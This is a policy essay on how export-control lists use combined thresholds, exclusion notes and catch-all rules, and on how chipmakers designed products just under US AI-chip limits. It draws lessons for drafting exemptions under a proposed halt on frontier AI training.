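One number is rarely enough to separate a weapon-maker's purchase from an ordinary one. The Nuclear Suppliers Group lists certain pulsed carbon dioxide lasers because they could help to separate uranium isotopes. A laser falls under entry 3.A.2.g only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It operates at wavelengths between 9,000 and 11,000 nanometres.
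- It fires more than 250 pulses a second.
- Its average output power is above 500 watts.
- Each pulse lasts less than 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second).

If the entry specified only power, it would cover the lasers that factories use for cutting and welding, which typically have a power of 1 to 5 kilowatts. Raising the power threshold would exempt the lasers of concern before the factory ones. Pulse length distinguishes the two. The group explains in a note that industrial lasers either run continuously or fire pulses longer than 200 nanoseconds.

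A FLOP threshold has the same fault as a laser entry that specifies only power. If a weather model needs more computation than a modest chatbot, no threshold can permit the weather model and forbid the chatbot. The rule would need a second property to separate them.

The entry for aluminium, 2.C.1, combines conditions on strength and shape. It covers alloys capable of 460 MPa or more at 20 °C, but only as tubes or solid cylinders with an outside diameter of more than 75 mm. Without the shape condition it would also cover aircraft sheet metal, and without the strength condition it would also cover irrigation pipes. The 75 mm threshold is not arbitrary, since the same list covers tools for forming centrifuge rotors with an inside diameter of 75 to 650 mm and also uses 75 mm in an exclusion note on maraging steel.

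The Australia Group's entry for chemical reactors specifies both the vessel's volume and the material of the surfaces that touch the chemicals. Together, these criteria pick out vessels that are large enough for production and can survive the corrosive ingredients of nerve agents. Volume alone would also cover vessels in dairies and paint factories, while material alone would cover laboratory glassware too small to make a weapon in quantity. For fermenters, in which microbes grow, the group specifies both capacity and the ability to keep the microbes from escaping into the air. This excludes brewery fermenters, which are large but have no need to contain their yeast.

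Quantum computers, the newest of these examples, calculate with qubits, units that can hold a combination of 0 and 1. A large and reliable quantum computer could break much of the encryption in use today. The European Union added quantum computers to its list in 2025 as 4A506. The same update addressed risks on which the multilateral regimes could not reach unanimity, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025). The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *New Zealand Explanatory Statement 2025* (2025) describes national controls on emerging technology, some of them on computers, that the country introduced "alongside other like-minded countries". Governments can thus adopt the same entry without the agreement of every member of a regime.

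The entry pairs the number of qubits with an error rate because a machine's usefulness depends on both. Suppose a calculation takes 1,000 operations, each on a pair of qubits. If one operation in 100 goes wrong, the chance of finishing without a fault is 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000. If one in 1,000 goes wrong, the chance is 37 per cent. A machine with thousands of unreliable qubits may therefore be less useful than one with a few hundred good ones. Ten perfect qubits would be of no concern, because an ordinary computer can imitate them by keeping track of 2^10, or 1,024, numbers, but that count doubles with every extra qubit. The entry sets the two limits on a sliding scale, so that a machine with more qubits needs a licence at a higher error rate.

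Drafters use "or" when a single feature is enough to cause concern. A milling machine falls under entry 1.B.2 if its positioning accuracy is better than 6 µm, if it has at least two rotary axes for shaping contours, or if it can coordinate five or more axes at once. A less accurate machine can still make the complex curved parts that the group worries about if it has enough axes. If a machine can do at least two of turning, milling and grinding, officials must assess it against each entry that applies. A maker therefore can't avoid the rules for milling machines by calling a machine a lathe if it also mills. The same rule would stop a developer from presenting a model with both medical and general abilities as purely medical.

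### How governments choose an item and its number

The member states of the Wassenaar Arrangement have published their criteria for adding items to their dual-use list. They agreed on the first version in 1994, while still negotiating the arrangement, and amended it in 2004 and 2005. The arrangement's *Control Lists* page still lists the criteria beside the current list, which includes changes agreed in December 2025.

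As set out in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Best Practice Documents* (2018), an item must first be a "major or key" element for a country's own development, production, use or enhancement of military capabilities. Governments should then evaluate it against four criteria:

- **Foreign availability outside the member states.** If companies elsewhere sell an equivalent lathe, requiring a licence costs members sales without keeping lathes from anyone.
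- **The ability to control exports effectively.** A five-tonne machine passes through customs, whereas a small component that shops sell by the million is close to impossible to track.
- **The ability to specify the item clearly and objectively.** Exporters and officials should reach the same answer from the same measurements.
- **Control by another regime.** If another regime already controls the item, Wassenaar should normally leave it alone, unless extra coverage is necessary or the regimes have different concerns.

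The criteria have no weights and don't produce a number, and governments may disagree about how to trade one against another. Wassenaar keeps two shorter lists within its dual-use list, the Sensitive List and the Very Sensitive List, for items of greater concern. Sensitive items must be "directly related" to advanced military capabilities, and very sensitive items must be "essential" to the most advanced military capabilities. Governments should develop the thresholds for both lists "on a case-by-case basis". Materials and components in general commercial use should stay off the Sensitive List.

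Some of these criteria would also apply to exempt AI. An exemption needs an objective specification at least as much as an export list does. Effective control matters too, because a FLOP limit so low that it applied to every university's computers would be very hard to enforce. Foreign availability is less relevant to a worldwide halt, but it would become pressing if a major country stayed out and its companies sold what other countries had given up.

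Drafters can often use a scale from physics to set a threshold. A thin-walled tube spinning about its axis bursts when its wall moves at roughly √(σ/ρ), where σ is the strength of the material and ρ its density. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's thresholds, put into this formula with typical densities, give the following speeds.

| Material | Strength threshold | Typical density | Bursting speed at the threshold |
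|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium alloy | 460 MPa | 2,800 kg/m³ | About 405 m/s |
| Titanium alloy | 900 MPa | 4,500 kg/m³ | About 450 m/s |
| Maraging steel | 1,950 MPa | 8,000 kg/m³ | About 490 m/s |

The three strengths differ by a factor of more than four, but the speeds are within about 20 per cent of one another. Real rotors must run below these speeds for safety. The group does not explain its figures in the list, but the pattern suggests that it based all three on how fast a tube can spin and expressed that speed as a strength, which steelworks already measure.

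For fibres, the list gets even closer to that quantity. Entry 2.C.7 divides a fibre's strength by its weight per unit of volume, which gives a length in metres. The threshold for carbon fibre is 235,000 m, the length at which a hanging fibre would break under its own weight.

### Moving the line

This physics does not determine the exact threshold. Governments could move the strength threshold in the aluminium entry while leaving the shape condition alone. Two common alloys are useful reference points. Alloy 6061, a general-purpose metal, reaches about 310 MPa in its usual hardened form, and alloy 7075, which aircraft makers use, reaches about 570 MPa.

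| Strength threshold | Bursting speed at the threshold | Alloys above it | Typical ordinary uses of thick tubes and bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 MPa | About 460 m/s | A few specialised alloys | Very few |
| 460 MPa (the actual figure) | About 405 m/s | 7075 as well | Aircraft fittings, machine parts |
| 300 MPa | About 330 m/s | 6061 as well | Masts, lamp posts, building columns |

With a threshold of 600 MPa, hardly any honest company would need a licence, but a centrifuge programme could buy 7075 aluminium without one. At 300 MPa, the entry would also cover buyers who could accept slower rotors and build more of them to compensate. But it would cover lamp-post makers too, and licensing officers would have to find the rare suspicious order among many more harmless ones. Past some point, lowering the threshold might even stop fewer weapons purchases, since each application would get less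 attention. The "and" limits the extra work, because sheets and thin tubes stay outside the entry at any strength.

No threshold would reveal what the buyer wants the metal for. In 2001 and 2002, Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of 81 mm tubes of alloy 7075, which met both conditions of the entry. American intelligence agencies believed they were for centrifuge rotors. After the 2003 invasion, investigators concluded that Iraq had wanted them for conventional artillery rockets.

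This is tolerable in export control because crossing a threshold only starts a review. Before approving a sale, a government in the Nuclear Suppliers Group should obtain a statement of where and how the buyer will use the item, and an assurance that it will not be used in a nuclear explosive. Officials also consider whether the item suits its stated use. A harmless buyer of strong tubes usually gets them after a delay, whereas a harmless developer above a FLOP limit would need an exemption.

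## How do the lists let ordinary goods through?

The lists release most ordinary goods in advance, so licensing officers never see them. A release clause has to free a harmless item without freeing a dangerous one that resembles it, so release clauses are the closest existing model for an AI exemption. Most of these clauses appear in the UK government's list of December 2025, in wording that closely follows the regimes' own texts.

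### Exclusion notes

An exclusion note in a list entry exempts items the entry would otherwise cover. Entry 4A001 covers computers rated to work below −45 °C or above 85 °C. Its note exempts "computers specially designed for civil automobile, railway train or 'civil aircraft' applications". A car's engine controller, which has to survive next to a hot engine, therefore needs no licence under this entry, but a computer with the same rating designed for oil drilling does.

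Some notes rely on the maker's description much more than others. One note on sonar exempts depth sounders that work vertically, scan no more than 20 degrees to either side and only measure depth, measure the distance to submerged objects or find fish. A fishing boat's sounder qualifies, but one that scans 45 degrees sideways doesn't, whatever its maker calls it. Entry 5A001.j covers systems that extract messages from a national-scale internet network, search them for individuals and map who is connected to whom. Its note exempts any such system "specially designed" for a "marketing purpose". It therefore exempts an advertising firm's system but not a secret police force's, even if the two have much the same abilities.

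An exemption for "driving models" would work like the marketing note. To work like the sonar note, it would need a limit an engineer could check, for example that the model can output only steering, braking and acceleration commands.

Exemptions based on dates are harder to manipulate. The arms list's entry on firearms exempts rifles made before 1938, and nobody can make more of them. A halt could exempt models trained before a certain date in the same way, provided that further training counted as making a new model. However, a note exempts an item only from the entry it appears in. The old rifles fall under a separate British entry, so an exporter who read only the note could break the law.

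### Encryption and primary function

Entry 5A002 covers products that use encryption to keep data secret. For ciphers that encrypt and decrypt with the same key, it applies to keys "in excess of 56 bits". Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found a 56-bit key in under three days, and ordinary web traffic now uses at least 128 bits. Nearly every current product is over the threshold, so key length no longer separates sensitive products from ordinary ones. The same would happen to a FLOP threshold if ordinary training runs outgrew it, and the exemptions alone would then have to separate ordinary runs from sensitive ones.

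The encryption entry sorts products mainly by their primary function, as these examples show:

| Product | Primary function | What the encryption supports | Result under 5A002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device that encrypts an embassy's calls | Information security | The primary function | Controlled |
| Large office router | Networking | The primary function | Controlled |
| Server | Computing | Storage and processing | Controlled |
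| Printing press that encrypts its own control signals | Printing | The primary function | Free |
| The same press with secure messaging for its operators | Printing | Messaging, a secondary function | Controlled if the messaging software would be on its own |

Other notes can still free some of the controlled products, including many routers and servers.

Primary function is probably the best test for defining narrow AI. It allows a product to contain something powerful as long as the product's main job is ordinary. An AI exemption has to do the same, because tumour detectors and chatbots share most of their methods. The functions that bring a product under control are general ones, such as computing and communication, and a halt could similarly disqualify models whose primary function is conversation, programming or general reasoning. The last row of the table suggests a rule for secondary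 abilities. If a hospital's model could also write software, officials would judge that ability as though the developer were training a separate programming model.

Primary function is also the easiest criterion to misdescribe, because the list doesn't define it and the exporter usually makes the first assessment. This matters little for a printing press, since anyone can see what it does. But a general language model sold mainly to hospitals could honestly be described as a clinical assistant, and officials would have no model to examine before the training run.

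Another note on this entry gets closer to a technical definition of narrowness. It exempts items for a "connected civil industry application", which means a networked consumer or industrial use other than information security, digital communication, or general-purpose networking or computing. A device can qualify if its encryption protects only "non-arbitrary data", such as temperature or flow readings that the user cannot change. An electricity meter that encrypts its readings can be exempt, but a home gateway that encrypts whatever its owner sends through it can't qualify under this note. The AI equivalent would be a model that accepts only X-ray images and returns one of 14 diagnoses, rather than one that accepts and writes any text. An official could check these limits in the design before training. The developer could later remove them, so the exemption would need a condition like the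 note's requirement that the user cannot easily change the encryption.

The entry also exempts mobile phones customised for one civil industry, but only if the original phone already qualified for release and the customisation does not change its encryption. Under a similar rule, a hospital version of a general chatbot would have the same status as the chatbot.

### Goods on sale to everyone

The Cryptography Note, often called the mass-market note, exempts encryption products that the public can buy without restriction "from stock at retail selling points", including online and by telephone. The buyer must be able to install the product without much help and must not be able to change its encryption easily. The product must also interest "a wide range of individuals and businesses", its price must be available without consulting the seller, and the seller must give the government details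 on request. A laptop with an encrypted disk normally qualifies, but an encryption system built to order for banks does not.

This test would work backwards for AI, exempting a chatbot that anyone can subscribe to but not a tumour detector sold to hospitals by individual quotation. The note exempts widely sold goods partly because governments can't control their export. That reason doesn't apply to a halt on frontier training, which acts before the product exists. But the duty to supply details on request is worth copying, since it lets a government check a claim without reviewing every product in advance.

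### Releases for medicine

Exemptions for medical goods vary in how precisely they define medicine. The encryption entry excludes encryption that supports "medical records management", which exempts a hospital's records system but not a general messaging service its doctors use.

The entry for disease-causing organisms and toxins exempts vaccines, which the list defines as products that are intended to prevent disease and are licensed, or authorised for marketing or clinical trials, by the regulator in the country that makes or uses them. A licensed anthrax vaccine is exempt, but a live anthrax culture needs an export licence even if a vaccine laboratory orders it. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have also agreed to exempt equipment specially designed for medical use that contains an item from their dual-use list. An eye-surgery machine containing a listed laser is therefore exempt,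 but the laser alone is not.

The vaccine definition is the best of these to borrow because it requires an outside authority to have approved the product for medical use. A halt could likewise exempt a medical model only after a medical regulator had approved it. But the regulator would be checking whether the model was safe for patients, and a very capable general model might pass that test easily, so somebody else would have to check that the model was not general. Exempting AI "for medical use" with no approval requirement would be closer to the Wassenaar rule, but there would be no physical machine to make a false claim difficult.

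### Listed parts and mixtures

Many uncontrolled products contain a controlled part. Under General Note 2 of the UK list, the part brings the product under control only if it is the product's "principal element" and someone can feasibly remove it or use it for another purpose. Officials decide whether it is the principal element by weighing its quantity, its value, the technological know-how involved and any special circumstances.

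A computer counts as the principal element of a system if it accounts for more than 35 per cent of the system's value. Suppose a factory-inspection machine sells for £1 million and cannot work without its computer, which is powerful enough to need a licence on its own. If the manufacturer paid £200,000 for the computer, the share is 20 per cent and the computer has the same status as the machine. At £400,000 the share is 40 per cent, and the computer needs its own licence. However, image-enhancement equipment that is specially designed for another machine and does only what that machine requires has the same status as the machine even above 35 per cent.

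Price would be a poor test for an AI model, because copying one costs almost nothing. A driving model might account for a small part of a car's price and still be its most dangerous component. Whether the model can be removed would be a better test, since anyone who can read the weights can usually copy them out of the product within minutes. A general model inside an ordinary product should therefore count as a general model unless the developer keeps users from accessing the weights.

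Australia Group members generally exempt a chemical mixture from control if no single listed ingredient makes up more than 30 per cent of its weight, with lower limits in some cases. The UK list defines a mixture as a product whose components "do not react together" in storage. Triethanolamine is used in cosmetics and cement additives but can also be used to make a mustard agent. A cement additive that is 20 per cent triethanolamine is exempt, but a drum of the pure chemical is not. The weakness is that the rule doesn't limit total quantity, so 50 tonnes of the additive, containing ten tonnes of triethanolamine, are also exempt.

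A percentage rule would have the same weakness to a greater degree if applied to training data. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If a developer trained a "95 per cent medical" model on ten trillion tokens, the other five per cent would be 500 billion tokens, more than the roughly 300 billion OpenAI used to train GPT-3, a general language model released in 2020.

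### "Specially designed"

Many entries and notes depend on the words "specially designed", which the UK list's glossary does not define. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that some governments interpret the concept more strictly than others.

The United States has had its own definition since October 2013. BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, describes the approach as "catch and release". The definition catches items in two ways:

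- It catches any item whose development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the listed performance, in the words of BIS's *Specially Designed Decision Tool*.
- It also catches any part, component, accessory, attachment or software for use in or with a listed item.

On its own, the second rule would cover every screw in a fighter jet, so the definition releases parts, accessories and software on several grounds. Screws, bolts and other fasteners are released regardless of what they go into. A part is also released if it matches one already in production for an ordinary product, even if it was first developed for a weapon. These releases don't apply to complete products, such as a whole aircraft, which are covered only by the first rule.

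BIS gives the example of a fuel pump from a lightly controlled aircraft that is in production. If a company reshapes the pump only to fit a military aircraft, the pump is still exempt. If the company also increases the fuel flow, the pump loses its exemption. An AI rule could make the same distinction. A developer could adapt an exempt model to a new brand of scanner without reapplying, but would have to reapply before adding a new ability.

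Catch and release suits a halt because a size threshold can catch every large training run and a list of grounds can then release some of them. BIS deliberately avoided subjective grounds such as "insignificant" parts, whereas under MIRI's proposal a Director-General would decide what was "safe". Under the US rules, a company whose part meets none of the grounds can still ask the government to release it, but the Commerce, Defense and State Departments must all agree.

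The American definition releases a part or program that its maker developed for general purposes, without any particular product in mind. This makes sense in export control, because a general-purpose pump is unlikely to be critical to a missile. A halt would have to drop this ground for release, because it would exempt the general-purpose models that the halt is meant to stop, while leaving models built for one job restricted.

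The phrase "specially designed" has a different effect in an exclusion note. There, exporters apply the two rules that bring an item within the definition and ignore the releases that take items out of it, so a broad definition exempts more goods. If an AI exemption covered software "specially designed" for hospital equipment, this reading could exempt any program for use with that equipment, including a general language model. Drafters would need a narrower phrase, such as "able to perform only".

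### "Required" technology

The lists also control know-how, which can take the form of blueprints, formulae, algorithms or training. Most of the know-how behind a controlled product is ordinary, so the UK list generally controls only what is "required", meaning the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or extending the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions".

Suppose a lathe meets a controlled accuracy level because its maker has found a way to correct for the bending of its frame. The correction method is required technology, but the drawings for the lathe's casing are not, because a less accurate lathe could use the same casing. The method stays controlled even if a buyer wants it for an uncontrolled machine.

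SIPRI applies this test to AI and concludes that basic machine-learning algorithms would mostly fail it, even where the finished model is subject to control, because they have so many uses. Training data is more revealing because, as developers select, label and structure it, it increasingly reflects what they want the model to do. For a halt, this suggests paying more attention to the data than MIRI's whitelist of techniques does. A narrow developer could use any common algorithm but would have to show that its data contained nothing peculiarly responsible for general ability. Researchers may not be able to identify such data, however. General ability seems to come from the breadth and quantity of the data as a whole, in which case the developer could not prevent it by leaving out a few files.

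### Published information and basic research

The UK list's general notes exempt any technology or software "in the public domain", meaning that it has been made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright does not count as a restriction. The source code of an encryption program is therefore exempt if anyone may download it and pass it on, but not if its owner shows it only to customers who promise to keep it secret.

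The public-domain release would be a poor way to exempt open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, found that American controls on AI software applied only to closed-weight models. That is reasonable for exports, since a licence requirement achieves little once copies are all over the world. But a halt restricts the making of the model, and publication makes a mistaken exemption harder to correct, because a company can restrict or withdraw a model it runs on its own computers but nobody can recall a published one. If drafters copied the public-domain release, a developer could claim an exemption by promising to publish the weights. It would make more sense to require stronger evidence of narrowness from a developer who intends to publish, because strangers will be able to retrain the model.

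Licence terms are a smaller problem. Some developers publish weights but limit who may use them or for what purposes, so officials would have to decide whether those terms restrict "further dissemination".

The general notes also exempt technology that counts as basic scientific research. The research must aim principally at new knowledge of fundamental principles, and must not be "primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". The exemption covers a university's results on how electrons move through a new material, but not a chip maker's process for turning that material into a listed component.

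Applied to AI, this definition would exclude the narrow systems that an exemption is supposed to protect, such as tumour detectors, because training them has a specific practical aim. But a laboratory that trained an enormous general model to learn how abilities change with scale could argue that it had no such aim. In physics the release covers information, and somebody still has to build the dangerous object, whereas an AI experiment can itself produce that object. A halt could exempt the publication of theory and small experiments, but it would need a size limit on any training run presented as basic research.

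### Catch-all controls

An item released from the list may still be restricted, because catch-all controls can apply to released items as well as unlisted ones. According to SIPRI, these controls cover software and technology destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems. They also apply to items for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. Cremean notes that unlisted items of American origin remain subject to American end-use and end-user rules.

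A shop can export an ordinary encrypted laptop to a school without a licence, but it needs a licence for the same laptop if it knows that a missile programme will use it. This rule depends on purpose, like the general purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention. It lets governments write fairly generous releases, because they keep some power over harmful uses that the drafters didn't foresee.

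An AI exemption would need the same check on intent. A model could meet every listed condition for a medical exemption and still lose it if its developer intended to build a general system. This check would be the main protection against false claims about primary function, and officials could apply it without first rewriting the list.

A catch-all would be harder to enforce for training than for exports. An exporter may notice that a customer's address or order looks suspicious. A developer that trains a model for its own use has no customer, so the company best placed to notice a suspicious run may be the cloud company that rents out the chips. It could report a "radiology" customer whose run was a hundred times larger than any previous one. Even in exports, software transfers are hard to see, and SIPRI says enforcement relies on methods such as specialised audits with digital forensics.

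A catch-all also needs a clear definition of the forbidden use. Governments know what a nuclear weapon is, but SIPRI finds no agreement on which military and security uses of AI call for particularly strict controls. "General ability" would be at least as hard to agree on. If officials could withdraw an exemption on such vague grounds, honest developers of narrow models might not risk an expensive training run. They would probably want a binding ruling before they started, like those export authorities often give companies that are unsure about a customer.

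## What happens when makers design products to fall just under a threshold?

When a threshold is published, manufacturers know exactly what they can sell without a licence and can design products to match. Computer hardware is the best case to study, because governments have revised its thresholds more often than any others. For most of that history, though, they did so because ordinary machines kept getting faster, not because manufacturers were designing to the limits.

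### The older limits on computers

In the 1990s governments rated computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the United States applied national security controls to computers above 260 MTOPS until 1998, when it raised the limit to 2,000. By 2006, several more increases had brought the limit to 190,000, about 730 times the original 260.

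Raising the limit did not fix the flaws in CTP as a measure. It counted calculations on short numbers, which cheap processors had been designed to do quickly for sound and video, and this could double a machine's apparent value for scientific work. It also rated a cluster of off-the-shelf computers much like a specialised vector supercomputer, which applies one instruction to a long row of numbers at once and was more useful to weapons designers. Officials had considered other formulas since 1999, some of which included memory speed or the speed of links between processors. They rejected these because the terms were hard to define or because makers would have had to hand over more confidential data.

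In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to switch to adjusted peak performance (APP). APP counts only calculations on 64-bit numbers, in trillions per second, and multiplies the result by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The bureau called the 0.3 factor "a rough approximation". The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, so a vector machine reached it at about 0.83 trillion calculations a second and an ordinary cluster at 2.5 trillion.

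Ordinary machines then caught up with the new limit too. In 2015 the members agreed to raise it, according to Visual Compliance's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation, Removal of Foreign National Review Requirements*, and in 2023 the United States raised its limit from 29 to 70, which is 93 times the 2006 limit.

### Total processing performance

An AI chip can be very powerful and still score poorly on APP, because developers train models mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Officials removed short calculations like these from the formula in 2005 because counting them exaggerated a machine's scientific value. In October 2022 the United States therefore adopted a separate measure for AI chips sold to China.

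The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets out the current version, called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second a chip can, at its peak, multiply two numbers and add a third. The industry counts that step as two operations, so the speed on the data sheet is usually 2 × MacTOPS. If a chip has several processing units, the maker adds up their scores.

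Nvidia's H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which assumes the chip can skip many multiplications by zero, but the rule doesn't count that speed-up. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its highest score applies, so the maker can't report a lower one.

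### The A800 and H800

The first version of the entry, in October 2022, had two main tests. A chip needed a licence for China if its performance multiplied by bit length was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls* (Gupta and Reddie, 2023) observes that these figures match Nvidia's A100 almost exactly. The paper presents the tests as alternatives, but the chips Nvidia went on to sell in China could only have been legal if a chip needed a licence only when it met both.

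Within about a month, Nvidia announced the A800, an A100 with its link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. It followed with the H800, an H100 with its link speed cut from 900 to 400. Neither chip lost any speed in the low-precision calculations that the rule measured. Intel also made a slower version of its Gaudi 2 chip for China.

The table uses published specifications. Performance density, in the fourth column, is the measure that the United States added in 2023.

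| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | Licence for China, 2022 thresholds | Licence for China, 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The link test made sense because developers spread the training of a large model over thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results, and slow links leave them waiting. But programmers can reduce the waiting by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that chips outside the controls could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* reports that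 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model on H800s. The model's release caused the technology-heavy Nasdaq share index to fall 3.1 per cent in one day.

### Performance density and the H20

The revision of October 2023 dropped the link test. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough on its own, so the A800 and H800 both needed licences. The bureau also expected makers to respond with smaller chips that buyers could combine, and it added performance density to stop them:

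Performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area, so a maker can't dilute the figure by adding cheap silicon of an older type. For data-centre chips, the two measures produced these bands:

| TPP | Performance density | Sale to China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence needed, normally refused |
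| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence needed, normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Allowed after notice to the government, unless it objects within 25 days |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | The same |
| Anything else | | No licence under this entry |

Suppose Nvidia cut the H100's design into equal pieces and sold each as a separate chip. If the rule limited only TPP, four pieces would be enough to avoid it, since each would score 3,956. Under the 2023 rule, eight pieces would still need licences, because each would score 1,978 and have the same density as the whole chip, 19.4. Ten pieces would not need licences, because each would score 1,582, but the buyer would need ten times as many chips and a way to connect them.

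Nvidia instead made the H20, which was the same size as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, but had much of its processing switched off. Its TPP of 2,368 was just under 2,400, and its density of 2.9 was under 3.2. Unused silicon still counts as area, so a maker can lower a large chip's density by switching off more of it. Because the link test was gone, the H20 had the H100's full link speed. Its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it useful for running existing models even though it was weak at training new ones.

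The second rule constrained Nvidia more than the first, although Nvidia redesigned its chips quickly both times. The H800, designed for the first rule, kept all of the H100's measured performance, whereas the H20, designed for the second, kept 15 per cent. The main advantage of combining measures is that the chips that fit under the threshold are worse.

The US government closed the gap in April 2025 by telling Nvidia that it needed licences for the H20, and then said in July that it would grant them.

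The 2023 rule also exempted chips "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" from the entry if their TPP was under 4,800. Marketing is easy to change, but the cap limited how much a maker could gain by relabelling a chip. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming computers, scores about 5,300, so the company produced a version for China with about a tenth fewer processing cores and a score of about 4,700. An exemption for medical AI could likewise combine a purpose test with a cap on the size of the training run that applies regardless of the stated purpose.

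### The China rule of January 2026

The terms for China changed again on 15 January 2026, this time through a change in policy. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials decide case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and normally refuse anything faster. The rule's examples of qualifying chips are Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so in this case the government appears to have fitted the threshold to the product. The new TPP limit is more than four times the 4,800 at which refusals started under the 2023 rule.

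A chip below the ceiling still needs a licence, and several of the conditions make it harder to design a chip specially for the rule:

- The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out.
- The total performance shipped to China must not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers in the same product.
- The applicant must explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch.
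- An independent American laboratory, with no stake in the sale, must test a sample of each batch before export.

Nvidia made the H20 for China and did not sell it to American customers. A chip like it could not qualify under the second condition, which limits sales to China to half of American sales. The condition is a clever safeguard because it depends on what ordinary buyers want as well as on the chip's specifications. It would be difficult to copy for AI models trained for one hospital group or one car maker, since they may have no other buyers. The duty to explain changes would transfer more easily. A developer whose run stopped at 99 per cent of the permitted FLOP could have to explain why.

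### Range and payload

The Missile Technology Control Regime handles the same problem differently. It applies its strictest controls to rockets and drones that can carry a payload of at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. These limits would be easy to avoid if governments accepted the maker's description, because a missile flies further with a lighter warhead. The regime therefore requires governments to account for the trade-off between range and payload. They must also assume full fuel tanks and the flight path that gives the greatest range, and ignore operating restrictions such as the reach of a drone's radio link.

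A rough calculation can show how much range a rocket gains from a lighter warhead. A rocket's speed when its fuel runs out is about v × ln(m₀/m₁) minus losses to gravity and air, where v is its exhaust speed, m₀ its mass at launch and m₁ its mass without fuel. Take a six-tonne rocket with four tonnes of fuel, an 800 kg warhead, an exhaust speed of 2,300 metres a second and losses of 840 metres a second. It reaches about 1,690 metres a second and flies roughly 290 km, just inside the limit. With a 500 kg warhead, the same rocket reaches about 1,940 metres a second and flies roughly 385 km.

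In the early 1990s, the United States and China disagreed over whether China's M-11 missile fell under a threshold. China gave the missile's range as slightly less than 300 km with a warhead of about 800 kg. American officials argued that it would fly further with 500 kg, and in 1994 China agreed to judge missiles by their inherent capability.

The trade-off rule keeps both thresholds but has officials compare them with the best version the buyer could make from the product, rather than the version on sale. TPP similarly uses a chip's highest score across bit lengths. But the chip rules have no equivalent for trade-offs between calculation speed, link speed and memory speed, which is how the A800 and the H20 avoided the controls. For AI, the rule would mean judging a model by what its developer could turn it into with the further training that the halt allows. That requires predicting the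 result, and rocket engineers have much better equations for this than AI developers do.

### Critics and defenders of thresholds

Gupta and Reddie object that no single figure ranks chips correctly for every kind of AI. Language models depend heavily on moving data quickly, while the older networks used for image recognition do more arithmetic on each piece of data. Their example is the Cerebras WSE-2, a chip the size of a dinner plate with 123 times as many cores as an A100. It sends little data elsewhere, so link speed is a poor measure of its performance, and they say it fell below the 2022 thresholds. They want limits tied to particular kinds of AI work, new figures every two years, and a review of the measures themselves every five. Nvidia took about a month to respond to the first rule, so a two-year cycle would leave makers long periods in which to sell chips designed to fall just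 under the limits.

Companies that commented on the 2022 rule made more practical complaints. One said only a small group of specialists could understand it. Others pointed out that the bureau had not defined an "operation", so two exporters could calculate different scores for the same chip. Another commenter argued that China's military mostly uses older chips that the rule doesn't cover.

The bureau accepted the point about operations and wrote the TPP formula in response. It rejected the claim about military chips, replying that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used in weapons design need advanced ones. It also defended acting before companies had time to prepare, since a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile.

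A more general defence of thresholds is that a product just under the limit is not by itself a sign of failure, since the company that makes it is obeying the rule. The important question is how dangerous the product is, and the H800 and the H20 differed greatly in this respect. The alternative formulas that officials rejected before 2005 might have ranked computers better, but exporters and licensing officers would have found them harder to apply.

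Regulators can also limit the total computing power sold instead of the performance of each chip. A US rule of January 2025 gave most countries a quota of 790 million TPP. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (Perkins Coie, 2025) equates this to roughly 50,000 high-end chips. Buyers can't get around a quota on the total by splitting their orders. However, this quota counted only chips above the existing thresholds, so makers would still have had a reason to design chips below them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule.

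### The time each revision takes

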